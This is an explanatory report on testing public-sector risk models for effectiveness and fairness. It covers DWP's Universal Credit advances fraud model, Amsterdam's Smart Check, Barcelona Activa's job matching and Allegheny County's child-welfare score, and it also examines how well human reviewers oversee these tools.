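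The 2.9 is also becoming outdated. DWP promised to retrain the model after the fairness assessment found that it referred some groups more often without being right about them more often. Trendall reported in April 2026 that an "effectiveness assessment" later in the year would give details of the retraining. The Department for Work and Pensions (2026) sent Parliament's Public Accounts Committee a letter about that assessment, dated 10 July and published on Parliament's website on 3 September. The 2.9 covers the year to March 2025, so it does not show how the retrained model performs.

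### How supervisors oversee credit models

Lenders have not solved the problem of selective labels either, but their routines for questioning a model are stronger than those of most benefit agencies. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set the standard for these routines in joint guidance in 2011. They told banks to have their models validated by people who neither built them nor depend on them, and who have enough authority to get them changed.

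Validators examine a model's design and data, including whether the people in the training data resemble those the model will score. They also compare the model with alternatives and check its predictions against later results. After launch, the bank keeps monitoring whether its applicants have changed, whether defaults match the forecasts and how often staff override the score. Most validators work for the bank, so this is usually first-party evaluation. Unlike a department that assesses itself, however, the bank has government examiners who can read the validation reports and press it to fix any problems they find.

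The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the 1974 law against discrimination in lending, requires lenders to give refused applicants the specific main reasons for the refusal or tell them that they can ask for the reasons. Someone who learns that the lender counted a debt they had already repaid can dispute that error. Such disputes catch errors in one person's records, but they can't show whether the model is wrong about thousands of people whose records are accurate.

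Lenders also run fair-lending tests, which compare approvals and prices between groups. When a model produces a large gap, a careful lender changes the inputs or the training to look for a less discriminatory version that predicts about as well. Selective labels can distort this search. If the lender measures accuracy only on people the old model accepted, the measure leaves out good customers whom the old model refused and the new one would correctly accept, so the new model may look worse than it is.

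The American rules behind these practices have weakened. In October 2025 the OCC told community banks that they could fit the frequency and depth of validation to their size and risks. That is reasonable for a small bank with simple models, but it leaves more to the bank's judgement. The legal reason to search for fairer models has weakened more. It comes largely from the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a policy can be unlawful because of its unequal effects even if nobody intended to discriminate. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to make enforcing the doctrine a low priority, and the OCC stopped examining banks for disparate impact that July. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing the doctrine from the rules under the 1974 Act.

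The European Union is moving the other way, although slowly. It classes credit scoring as high-risk, with duties that apply from 2 December 2027, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

### What a benefit agency could copy

Independent validation is the easiest of these practices to transfer. DWP had around 13,600 staff working on fraud, error and debt in March 2025, so it could assign a few statisticians to challenge its models and have them report to someone outside the fraud team. They would probably begin with questions that the public documents leave open, such as whether the model beats a short list of simple rules. DWP compares it with random selection, which is a low bar. The "alternatives considered" entry in the public record contains only the statement that DWP's other fraud controls complement the model.

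A validator would also ask whether the model is worth its cost. The National Audit Office reports that DWP can't separate the cost of building and running the model from its other spending on data analytics, so savings of £4.4 million over three years might be a good return or a loss. Deterrence could add to the benefit, and the time honest claimants spend finding evidence should count against the model.

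Monitoring would need firmer rules than DWP has published. DWP says in its record that it retrains the model after "a significant reduction in performance" or if a fairness assessment finds disparities, but it does not say how large either must be. A lender can usually compare its forecasts with repayments as they come in, but an agency has to keep paying for random checks, because otherwise it would not see that its model was missing a new type of fraud.

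Giving reasons is harder to copy. Telling claimants which details raised their score could help fraudsters, and an employee who doesn't know that a model made the referral can't explain why the payment is late. When refusing an advance, the employee can still say which evidence was missing or unconvincing, and the claimant can appeal in the usual way.

Benefit agencies should find control samples easier to justify than lenders do, provided that the checks are quick and nobody loses a payment just because their claim was picked. To learn about the people it refuses, a lender must risk money on loans it expects to go bad, while an agency only has to check some claims it was going to pay anyway.

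Banks rarely publish their validation reports, so following their example would not by itself make welfare models more open. Their secrecy matters less because examiners with power over the bank can see the work. People outside DWP have had less information, and even MPs received its 2024 fairness results in a private briefing. For the advances model, readers could answer most of the questions here with four yearly counts: requests the model referred, referred requests that employees refused, control cases that employees checked, and control cases that they refused. If DWP sampled high-risk and low-risk requests at different rates, readers would also need the sampling weights.

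## Testing whether a system treats groups differently

DWP has published more about how its Universal Credit advances model treats different groups than about how well the model works overall. In its July 2025 fairness assessment, DWP compared requests that the model had scored between April 2024 and March 2025 by the claimant's age, nationality, household type and reported illness. The department had few precedents to follow. Readers can learn more from its figures than it may have meant to disclose, but the rule it used to interpret them doesn't work.

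### Two ratios for each group

DWP compared groups by relative likelihood:

relative likelihood = share of the group that experiences an outcome ÷ share of the comparison group that experiences it

For each characteristic, the comparison group is the one with the most requests, because that makes the estimates steadier. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

DWP looked at referrals, where the model marks a request as high-risk and sends it to an employee, and correct referrals, where the employee then refuses the request. It calculated correct referrals as a share of all referrals, so the ratio for correct referrals compares the model's precision in the two groups.

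DWP also had to decide which differences matter. It used 95% confidence intervals to check whether chance could explain a ratio, but with this many requests even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. It therefore also applied the four-fifths rule, calling a ratio "notable" if it was below 0.80 or above 1.25. American regulators devised the rule in the 1970s for hiring, where they compared the shares of applicants who got the job. DWP compared the shares of people the model referred, which is a more demanding test than comparing the shares it left alone. If the model refers 1% of one group and 2.8% of another, the ratio of referrals is 2.8, but the shares left alone are 99% and 97.2%, a ratio of 0.98. Comparing the shares left alone would have shown almost no notable differences.

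| Group | Comparison group | Referral | Correct referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
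| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Only the 0.97 for non-UK nationals was statistically indistinguishable from 1.

### What the oldest claimants' ratio gives away

DWP advises caution about the over-66s, who make up only 0.1% of the data. They are also unusual, because people of that age get Universal Credit only through a partner or after moving from tax credits. The caution makes sense for the 0.23 figure, which may depend on a handful of refusals. But 0.1% of the data is probably several hundred people, and chance doesn't produce a referral ratio of 49 in a group that size. DWP doesn't give a reason for the ratio, but the training data may have included too few older claimants for the model to learn what an ordinary request from one looks like.

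The ratio also puts an upper limit on the referral rate, which DWP keeps secret. The model can't have referred more than 100% of the over-66s, so it referred at most about 2% of the 35-to-44s (100 ÷ 49.24). By the same arithmetic, it referred at most 5.7% of those aged 55 to 65. Since the 35-to-44s are the largest age group, the overall referral rate can't have been higher than about 4%, whatever the mix of the other ages.

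The 4% limit on the share of requests the model refers is much tighter than the 34% limit that follows from its effectiveness ratio of 2.9. If the 2.9 is right, the model catches at most about 12% of the fraud that DWP's employees would recognise. If it scores about a million requests a year, it refers at most 40,000. The roughly 2,300 refusals a year that Schofield reported to Parliament would then mean a precision of at least 6%. These limits are approximate because DWP counted only one request per claimant in the fairness analysis and the refusals are a three-year average.

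The low referral rate is partly good for claimants. Even among people aged 55 to 65, the model referred at most 6% of requests.

### How often the model refers people wrongly

DWP didn't publish how often each group experiences a wrong referral, meaning one that the employee goes on to approve. The two ratios nearly supply the answer. Suppose the model refers a share *r* of the comparison group's requests with precision *p*. Wrong referrals are then *r*(1 − *p*) of that group's requests. If the other group's referral ratio is *R* and its correct-referral ratio is *C*, the model refers *Rr* of its requests with precision *Cp*, so wrong referrals are *Rr*(1 − *Cp*) of the total. Dividing the second quantity by the first removes *r*:

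relative rate of wrong referral = *R*(1 − *Cp*) ÷ (1 − *p*)

The comparison group's precision, *p*, isn't public, but this hardly matters for ages 55 to 65. Because *C* is less than 1, the wrong-referral ratio is at least *R*, which is 2.80, whatever *p* is. If *p* is 30%, the ratio is 2.80 × 0.826 ÷ 0.7, or about 3.3.

| Group | Wrong-referral ratio if *p* is 5% | Wrong-referral ratio if *p* is 30% |
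|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | 1.65 | 1.52 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | 2.86 | 3.30 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 | 2.30 |
| Couples | 0.86 | 1.10 |
| Reported an illness | 0.38 | 0.44 |

The model refers couples less often than single people, but if its precision for single people, which is unknown, is above about 21%, it wrongly refers couples more often.

The formula divides wrong referrals by all requests, but a claimant might prefer to know the rate among honest requests. The two rates are almost the same as long as fraud is rare.

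### When two ratios move in the same direction

DWP considers a result "good" when the two ratios are consistent. If the model refers a group more often and those referrals are also more often correct, or if both ratios are lower, DWP takes this as a sign that referrals match how common fraud is in that group's requests. By this rule, the results were good for couples, people who reported an illness and the two youngest age groups, but needed attention for people over 45 and non-UK nationals.

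The rule does not distinguish precision from prevalence. In an invented example, two groups have 1,000 requests each, of which 100 are fraudulent in group A and 20 in group B. A model that works equally well for both groups catches half the fraud in each, with a precision of 25%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent requests | 100 | 20 |
| Requests referred | 200 | 40 |
| Correct referrals | 50 | 10 |
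| Wrong referrals | 150 | 30 |

Group B's referral ratio is 0.2, which matches the difference in fraud. Its correct-referral ratio is 1. When a model works equally well in two groups, the referral ratio changes with the prevalence of fraud and the correct-referral ratio stays at 1, so there is no reason to want them to move together. DWP notes that nobody knows whether an effective fraud model could keep the two ratios identical at all times. It probably couldn't, and doing so wouldn't make it fairer.

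The ratios for non-UK nationals, 2.27 and 0.97, are close to what a model equally precise for both groups would produce if fraud were more than twice as common among non-UK nationals' requests. DWP flagged this result for attention under its rule. It was right to investigate, because nobody outside the department knows whether fraud is that common among those requests, but the rule was a poor reason to do so. DWP also describes the result inconsistently, calling non-UK nationals' likelihood of correct referral "equivalent" in one place and "reduced" in another.

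The result for couples looks worse, although DWP considers it good. Suppose the model refers 1% of single people's requests and about 10% of those referrals are correct. Out of 100,000 requests from single people, employees would check 1,000 and refuse 100. Out of 100,000 from couples, they would check 830 and refuse about 20. They would therefore check ten requests from single people for each refusal, but about 42 from couples. On that evidence, the model should refer couples much less often than it does. The consistency DWP found also depends on the couples' referral ratio of 0.83, which is within the range DWP itself treats as too small a difference to be notable.

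### The outcome test and its blind spot

Economists usually read figures like these using the outcome test, which goes back to Gary Becker's work on discrimination. If police find contraband less often when they search drivers from one group than when they search other drivers, they probably searched that group on weaker grounds. Applied to the advances model, the test suggests that couples, people who reported an illness and people over 55 are referred on weaker grounds than the groups DWP compared them with. DWP read the figures the opposite way for couples and people who reported an illness.

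The outcome test can also mislead, because it should compare cases just above the referral threshold, but precision is an average over all the cases above it. Suppose the model refers any request with at least a 10% risk of fraud. Among single people, it refers 100 requests with a 12% risk and 100 with an 80% risk, for a precision of 46%. Among couples, it refers 200 requests with a 12% risk, for a precision of 12%. The threshold is the same for everybody, yet the couples' ratio is 0.26, close to the 0.24 that DWP found. DWP's figures can't show whether something like this is happening, but it could be, since a fraudster needs two stolen identities to pose as a couple and only one to pose as a single person.

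Equal precision can hide unequal treatment in the same way. Suppose every UK national the model referred had a 12% risk, while half the non-UK nationals it referred had a 6% risk and half had an 18% risk. Precision would be 12% for both groups, even though the model had referred some non-UK nationals at half the risk it required for UK nationals. The 0.97 therefore doesn't rule out that the model treats foreigners more harshly. Refusal also isn't a neutral measure of fraud. If employees find foreign documents harder to verify and so refuse honest requests more often, the model's referrals of non-UK nationals will look more accurate than they are.

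Statisticians call the averaging problem infra-marginality. Camelia Simoiu, Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel proposed a way around it in 2017 for police searches in North Carolina, where they had to estimate the officers' unrecorded thresholds with a statistical model. DWP's task is easier because its model scores every request. The department could compare refusal rates between couples and single people, or between UK and non-UK nationals, among requests that scored just above the threshold. If one group's borderline requests turn out to be fraudulent much less often, the model overstates that group's risk.

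### Why a model can't pass every test

In the invented example, the model had the same precision and detection rate for both groups, but it wrongly referred a much larger share of honest requests in group A (150 of 900, or 16.7%) than in group B (30 of 980, or 3.1%).

A developer could equalise these rates by referring another 133 honest requests from group B, which would help nobody and would cut precision there to about 6%. Or the developer could raise the bar for group A, and catch less of the fraud where fraud is most common. The following equation links the measures:

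share of honest requests referred = detection rate × [prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision]

If two groups have different prevalence, and the model has the same detection rate and precision in both, the share of honest requests it refers must differ between them, unless it never refers an honest request. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2017, during an argument over whether software that American courts used to predict reoffending was biased against Black defendants. The software's critics had compared error rates among people who didn't reoffend, its developer had compared precision, and both had correct figures. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a closely related result at about the same time.

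An agency therefore has to decide which measure matters most, and that should depend on how a referral affects people. If the main harm is delay and worry for honest claimants, the rate of wrong referrals deserves the most weight. If the concern is that the agency holds some groups to a different standard of suspicion, borderline cases matter more.

The result doesn't justify every gap, though. For people aged 55 to 65, the advances model has both lower precision and more wrong referrals. DWP could probably improve both by referring only the higher-scoring requests from this group. It would miss some fraud, since the model finds about 1.6 times as much fraud per request in this group as among people aged 35 to 44 (the product of the group's two ratios). To know how much it would miss, DWP would need the prevalence of fraud in each age group, which it could estimate by breaking its control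 sample down by age.

### The groups DWP could not test

Age was the only characteristic protected by the Equality Act 2010 that DWP measured. Universal Credit claimants can answer optional questions about the others, but fewer than 70% of the people the model referred gave a usable answer. DWP doesn't analyse a characteristic below that level, so it has no results by sex, ethnic group or religion.

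The 70% minimum is sensible. If 60% of referred claimants answered and half of those were women, the true share of women could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. But a department that has this problem every year can, for instance, survey a random sample of referred claimants and follow up until nearly all of them have answered. Trendall reported that Amnesty International told MPs that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination" while using this as an excuse. "Untestable" is too strong, because a survey could supply the missing data.

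DWP also says that nationality, household type and reported illness aren't protected characteristics. It has a point about the last two, because some couples on a joint claim aren't married and some reported illnesses don't meet the legal definition of disability. Its position on nationality is hard to follow, because the Act protects race and defines race to include nationality. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that DWP counted nationality among the protected characteristics in an earlier analysis, from February 2024.

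DWP also did not examine how characteristics combine. It explains that it had data on only one protected characteristic, but it could still have analysed age and household type together. The model's precision is about equally poor for claimants over 66 and for couples. Many claimants over 66 qualify through a partner, so the two results may have the same cause.

### How the results came out, and what DWP decided

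At a parliamentary hearing in 2023, officials acknowledged bias in DWP's fraud-detection AI and described the system as still learning, according to Tech Monitor's *DWP’s fraud and error checking AI still displaying signs of bias*. The Public Law Project reported that DWP, under pressure from the Public Accounts Committee, promised to publish its fairness analyses with its 2023–24 accounts. DWP withheld the results when the accounts came out.

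The Public Law Project then obtained the February 2024 analysis through a freedom-of-information request. The 11-page document was heavily redacted. It showed that DWP had found statistically significant differences in both referrals and outcomes for every characteristic it tested, but not which age groups or nationalities fared worse, or whether disabled people fared better or worse than others. DWP had concluded that there were no immediate concerns of unfair treatment and planned to repeat the analysis every quarter.

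The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, said in 2026 that earlier DWP tools had disproportionately flagged older, disabled and non-UK claimants, IBTimes UK reported. The redactions had left room for this claim, but the July 2025 figures for the advances model support it only on age and nationality. The model referred people who had reported an illness 0.37 times as often as other people. Reporting an illness is not the same as being disabled, so disabled people might still fare worse than that figure suggests, and other DWP tools may behave differently.

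In July 2025 DWP again concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and that continuing to use the model was reasonable and proportionate. It gave four reasons: an employee makes every decision, the results for couples and people with an illness were consistent, the delay for legitimate claimants is small, and the model finds fraud much better than random selection does. The second reason relies on the faulty rule. The fourth supports using a model, but has little to do with whether older people should bear more of its mistakes.

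The short delay is a better argument, because if a wrong referral did nothing worse than delay a payment by a day, even a ratio of 3.3 would be a modest injustice, given how few people the model refers. But one day is the median for referred requests that an employee approves. Up to half of those claimants may have waited longer, and DWP doesn't publish how long the slowest cases took or whether they came mostly from one group. The median also excludes honest people whom an employee wrongly refused. Claimants ask for an advance because they can't cover their bills until the first regular payment, so a week's delay could harm them.

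DWP's promise to retrain the model and repeat the analysis is less reassuring because of its rule for judging the results. Suppose retraining cut the referral ratio for ages 55 to 65 from 2.80 to 0.90 and left the correct-referral ratio at 0.58. That would be an improvement, but both ratios would be below 1, so DWP would call the outcome good and might stop there, even though referrals of older people would still be wrong more often. If the correct-referral ratio for non-UK nationals rose from 0.97 to 1.05, DWP would count the results as consistent even if the model still referred them 2.27 times as often.

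The Department for Work and Pensions' (DWP) July 2026 letter to Parliament is about the model's effectiveness. Fairness needs a separate test, because a retrained model could find more fraud and still widen the gap between age groups. DWP's published ratio also doesn't help outsiders check the IMA's conclusion about EU citizens, because it groups all non-UK nationals together.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

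Amsterdam tried to stop a model called Smart Check from treating groups differently before putting it into regular use, but abandoned it after a live trial. The model scored applications for social assistance and flagged those that seemed to need investigation. *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published a joint investigation of the project in June 2025, after the city gave their reporters unusual access.

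The city left nationality, gender and age out of the model. The model used 15 other details, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims, and learned from past investigations. In tests, the first version still wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others, because the remaining details carry some of the same information.

The developers responded by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted for more and others for less. Suppose investigators found errors in 400 of 1,000 Dutch applicants' cases and 600 of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants' cases. In the standard method, each Dutch case with an error counts as 1.25 cases and each non-Dutch case with an error as 0.83. For cases without errors, the weights are swapped. Both groups then have an error rate of 50% in the weighted data, so details that stand in for nationality become less useful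 for predicting errors. In Amsterdam, reweighting largely removed the gap in wrongful flags between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on the old data.

In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on real applications. The gap returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than others and women more often than men. The model was also not much better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The city ended the project that November.

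Reweighting changes the pattern in the training data. Amsterdam's training data came from people whom caseworkers had chosen to investigate, and new applicants did not necessarily follow the same pattern. A trial of a few months also produces few wrongful flags in each group, so part of the reversal may have been chance.

One pilot can't prove that fair welfare algorithms are impossible, though the case is sometimes told that way. Smart Check had also failed at its main task, so the city lost little by stopping. The decision would have been harder if the model had found far more errors than caseworkers but flagged too many women. Amsterdam's procedure still had two advantages over DWP's. Amsterdam compared its model with the caseworkers it would have replaced, whereas DWP compares its model with random selection. Amsterdam also checked for group differences in a limited trial before deciding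 whether to adopt the system.

### The Targeted Case Review trial

DWP has a chance to do something similar in its trial, under way in November 2026, of a model to choose claims for Targeted Case Review. According to IBTimes UK, DWP's most senior official, Sarah Healey, said the trial would follow existing safeguards and equality standards, and that the department would consider alternatives if the model performed badly. DWP says some of the selection criteria must stay confidential.

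Claimants have more at stake in reviews than in advances, because a review can lead DWP to suspend their regular payments. Many more people also go through reviews. DWP had reviewed 1.15 million claims by March 2025, according to the National Audit Office. If about a fifth were incorrect, as in recent reviews, more than 900,000 correct claims were reviewed. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson interviewed 22 claimants about their reviews for *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (2026). Interviews can reveal harms that ratios don't measure, but 22 people are too few to show whether reviews fall more heavily on some groups.

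DWP has had to justify the programme's selection methods before. Tech Monitor reported that at the 2023 hearing, the MP Jonathan Djanogly asked why DWP was paying for a project that found incorrect claims at the same 30% rate as random sampling. Neil Couling, the official in charge, replied that AI could achieve a higher hit rate. Random reviews over the same period as the trial would show whether he was right.

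Those random reviews would also make a good fairness test, and it would need far fewer reviews than a similar test for advances. With an error rate of about 20%, 400 random reviews in an age group would measure that group's rate to within about four percentage points. If 2% of advance requests are fraudulent, 400 random checks would find about eight frauds, too few to conclude much about any group. DWP could then compare each group's share of the model's selections with its share of all incorrect claims, which is the comparison its rule for the advances model is meant to make but doesn't.

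DWP would still have to decide what to do about a group that makes more honest mistakes than others. A claim can be incorrect without being fraudulent, and people with fluctuating earnings or complicated households have more chances to make mistakes. A model could select their claims often and accurately, but DWP might correct more of them by simplifying what it asks these people to report.

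## Testing the whole decision, including the person who makes it

Agencies that use scores usually answer criticism by saying that a person makes the decision. DWP gave this as a reason for keeping its Universal Credit advances model. Allegheny County's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* likewise describes the child-welfare score used around Pittsburgh as support for the staff who decide how to respond to reports of abuse or neglect.

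This defence could be true whether an office's staff catch most of the system's mistakes or approve every flag within seconds. An auditor can find out which they do, but only by testing more than the model.

### What an auditor has to measure

The obvious first measure is how often staff overrule the system, both by clearing cases it flagged and by acting on cases it didn't. This rate means little without knowing whether staff were right. Suppose a system flags 1,000 claims in each of two offices, and 300 of the flags in each are correct. Staff in each office clear 500 of the flagged claims, so both offices overrule half the flags. In one office, 450 of the cleared claims are false alarms, so 250 of the remaining 500 flags are correct and precision rises from 30% to 50%. In the other, staff clear claims more or less at random. They remove 350 false alarms and 150 correct flags, so precision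 stays at 30%.

To tell the offices apart, an auditor needs to know how the cleared cases turned out. The agency often doesn't know, because it doesn't follow up on those cases after closing them. This is the selective-labels problem again. One remedy is to have a second employee re-examine a random sample without seeing the score or the first decision.

The auditor also has to track what happens to the person while a decision is under review. If an agency stops someone's benefit, takes two months to review the case and then restores the payment, its records will show a successful human correction, even though the claimant went two months without the money. So an audit should record how long reviews take, whether payments continue during them, and what the claimant has to prove.

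Override rates also change for reasons unrelated to the system's quality. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) studied caseworkers in St. Louis who assign homeless households to emergency shelters or to scarcer transitional housing. Caseworkers shifted their overrides towards whichever type had newly available places, and they departed from the usual rule most often on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. The researchers had to reconstruct that rule from past decisions, so some apparent overrides may be errors in the reconstruction. Even so, an auditor who measured overrides for only one week could be misled.

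### Seven stages in Barcelona

The audit of Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, covers much more of a decision than most audits do. Galdón-Clavell followed about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings through seven stages, from September 2017 to September 2022.

| Stage | Who acts | What the agency can't check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Employer submits a vacancy | Employer | Whether anyone reviewed the requirements for discrimination |
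| 2. Agency assigns an analyst | Agency | How analysts' decisions compare |
| 3. Analyst chooses search terms | Analyst | Which terms the analyst chose |
| 4. Analyst searches the platform | Analyst and software | Which filters the analyst used, and how the software ranks people |
| 5. Platform returns profiles | Software | Who was left out |
| 6. Analyst draws up a shortlist | Analyst | Why the analyst included or excluded anyone |
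| 7. Employer interviews and hires | Employer | Most of what happens after the shortlist |

The overall results looked fair. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that chance could explain. From those shares, women were about 0.93 times as likely as men to be hired, comfortably within the four-fifths rule. The shortlists looked different once Galdón-Clavell separated the vacancies by salary and hours:

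| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women did as well as men for low-paid and part-time work, but worse for better-paid and full-time jobs. In the middle salary band, shortlisting women at the men's rate would have added about 20 women for every 1,000 considered. Women aged 46 to 55 also did worse than men of the same age, with a ratio of 0.77. An auditor who compared only registrations with hires would have missed these differences.

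The figures don't show that anyone discriminated. The agency's data don't include candidates' qualifications, skills or work experience, so men may have had more relevant experience for some of these jobs. Analysts may well take account of the hours a candidate wants, so candidates' preferences could explain some of the full-time gap, although Galdón-Clavell argues that they can't because analysts do the matching. The salary figures also seem to leave out many vacancies. Analysts shortlisted 11.89% of men overall, a higher rate than in any of the three salary bands, which is possible only if many entries have no recorded salary.

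The data has other problems. The paper reports that 24% of records lack gender, but also that men and women each account for more than 240,000 entries, which would leave gender missing from at most about 3%. Perhaps the two figures count different things. The agency doesn't systematically learn what employers do with its shortlists, so even the reassuring figure on hiring may rest on incomplete records. The dataset includes no one over 55, although people over 55 make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The auditors couldn't tell whether the agency failed to reach them or someone removed them from the dataset.

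Results for the smallest groups are weaker still. Analysts shortlisted non-binary candidates 0.295 times as often as men, but the group has only 285 entries, which means about ten shortlistings. The agency forwarded no non-binary candidates to employers, but this could easily be chance, because it forwarded only about 0.5% of Spanish candidates, and that rate would produce just one or two from a group of 285. The paper also lists 242 candidates from outside the EU and gives their forwarding rate as 0.077%, which works out to about 0.2 candidates, so at least one of those figures must be wrong or refer to something else.

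The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate halved from about 18% to 9%. The lower overall rate would have narrowed the gap even if women's relative chances had stayed the same, but it explains only part of the change. If men and women each made up half of the entries, analysts shortlisted women about 69% as often as men in 2017 and about 87% as often in 2022. An auditor applying the four-fifths rule would have objected in 2017 but not in 2022. The 0.786 figure combines all five years, so it may overstate the agency's current disparity.

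Neither the agency nor its critics can use this audit to judge the agency's human review. The platform lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did. The auditors couldn't separate the analysts' influence from the software's because the vendor kept its ranking logic secret and there was no log of searches and the reasons for them. The agency could keep such a log at little cost.

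### When the screen showed the wrong score

Allegheny County has better records. Its call screeners decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate, and since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to study how screeners respond to wrong scores, which nobody could ethically test on purpose. They calculated the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions.

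The system marked the highest-risk reports as "mandatory", and screeners needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. They investigated 66% of all marked reports and 57% of those marked only because of the fault. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest.

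The screeners heard the details of the call, could look up the records that the software had misread, and had learned the job before the score existed. New staff who have always worked with a score may not do as well. Still, more than half of the wrongly marked families were investigated. Some of those investigations may have been warranted, because most of the errors were small and even a correctly calculated score is only a prediction.

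Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) also examined whether the screeners made the tool's decisions fairer. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, they compared the screeners' decisions with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child with a high score.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
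|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Stapleton and colleagues conclude that the screeners reduced the tool's racial disparity, but the first row suggests that the screeners may just have kept deciding much as they had before. The comparison is also a little unfair to the tool, because that rule would have sent 58% of children to investigation, considerably more than the screeners did, and the county never intended to use the score by itself.

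Accuracy is even harder to judge. The researchers first found that the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the screeners. After the county sent corrected data, the researchers found the tool 2 points less accurate than the screeners and withdrew any firm conclusion about which was better.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. They examined 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 and estimate that the tool reduced the racial gap in investigations by 3.3 percentage points, from a starting point of 10.9. The reduction was largest among the highest-risk reports, where investigation is the default. Across all reports, the gap narrowed sharply in the year the tool was introduced and then widened again, though not to its earlier size.

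The screeners also seem to have made fewer mistakes. The share of reports that they closed, only for a child to enter foster care within six months, fell from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black families and from 1.5% to 1.2% for White families. Unnecessary investigations also fell. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes in the county could explain some of the improvement. Two of the article's three authors also helped develop the tool. Allegheny County's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* gives an 83% reduction in the gap among the highest-risk reports, compared with the 65% that Rittenhouse and colleagues found.

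It is also unclear whether the score made screeners more consistent, which was one reason for introducing it. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports no such effect among 11 screeners who had handled many cases both before and after the score was introduced. Rittenhouse and colleagues used more years of data, covering 29 screeners, and found that racial gaps varied less from one screener to another with the score in use.

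### A randomised trial in Colorado

The strongest evidence that staff can use a score well comes from another child-protection agency. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomly assigned families in a large Colorado county so that social workers could see a risk score for only some of them. The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five discussed each report and could consult or ignore the score. They wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

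Children whose families were in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the agency investigated about the same share of families in both groups. The teams didn't simply investigate the families with high scores. Their notes suggest that the score spared them from searching a family's history and left more time for what had changed recently. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) describes similar independence from the scores in transcripts from Douglas County, also in Colorado. Caseworkers there paid attention to very high and very low scores, ignored the middle ones, and rarely changed a decision to match the score.

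Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records, which the child-protection agency doesn't produce. This is a considerable strength, because their result doesn't depend on the agency's judgement of who was at risk. But their main result, the effect on a combined index of six kinds of hospital visit, was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), and they had specified the six parts in advance but not the index. Only about 4% of the children were Black, so the trial provides little evidence about racial disparities. I expect the effect to be smaller if the trial is repeated in a second county.

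### Experiments on over-reliance

Staff don't always correct bad advice from AI. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) describes a 2023 experiment in which 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some had no AI, some had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and others had advice from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

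The warning made little difference. Participants were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, and their oversight didn't prevent it from causing discrimination. The fair model reduced gender bias, but not bias by nationality, because participants still favoured applicants from their own country. They were choosing strangers for an online task, and the researchers paid them according to how well their choices performed. This gave them some reason to accept advice that was discriminatory but seemed accurate, but employers have the same incentive. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and clearer guidance on when to override AI advice.

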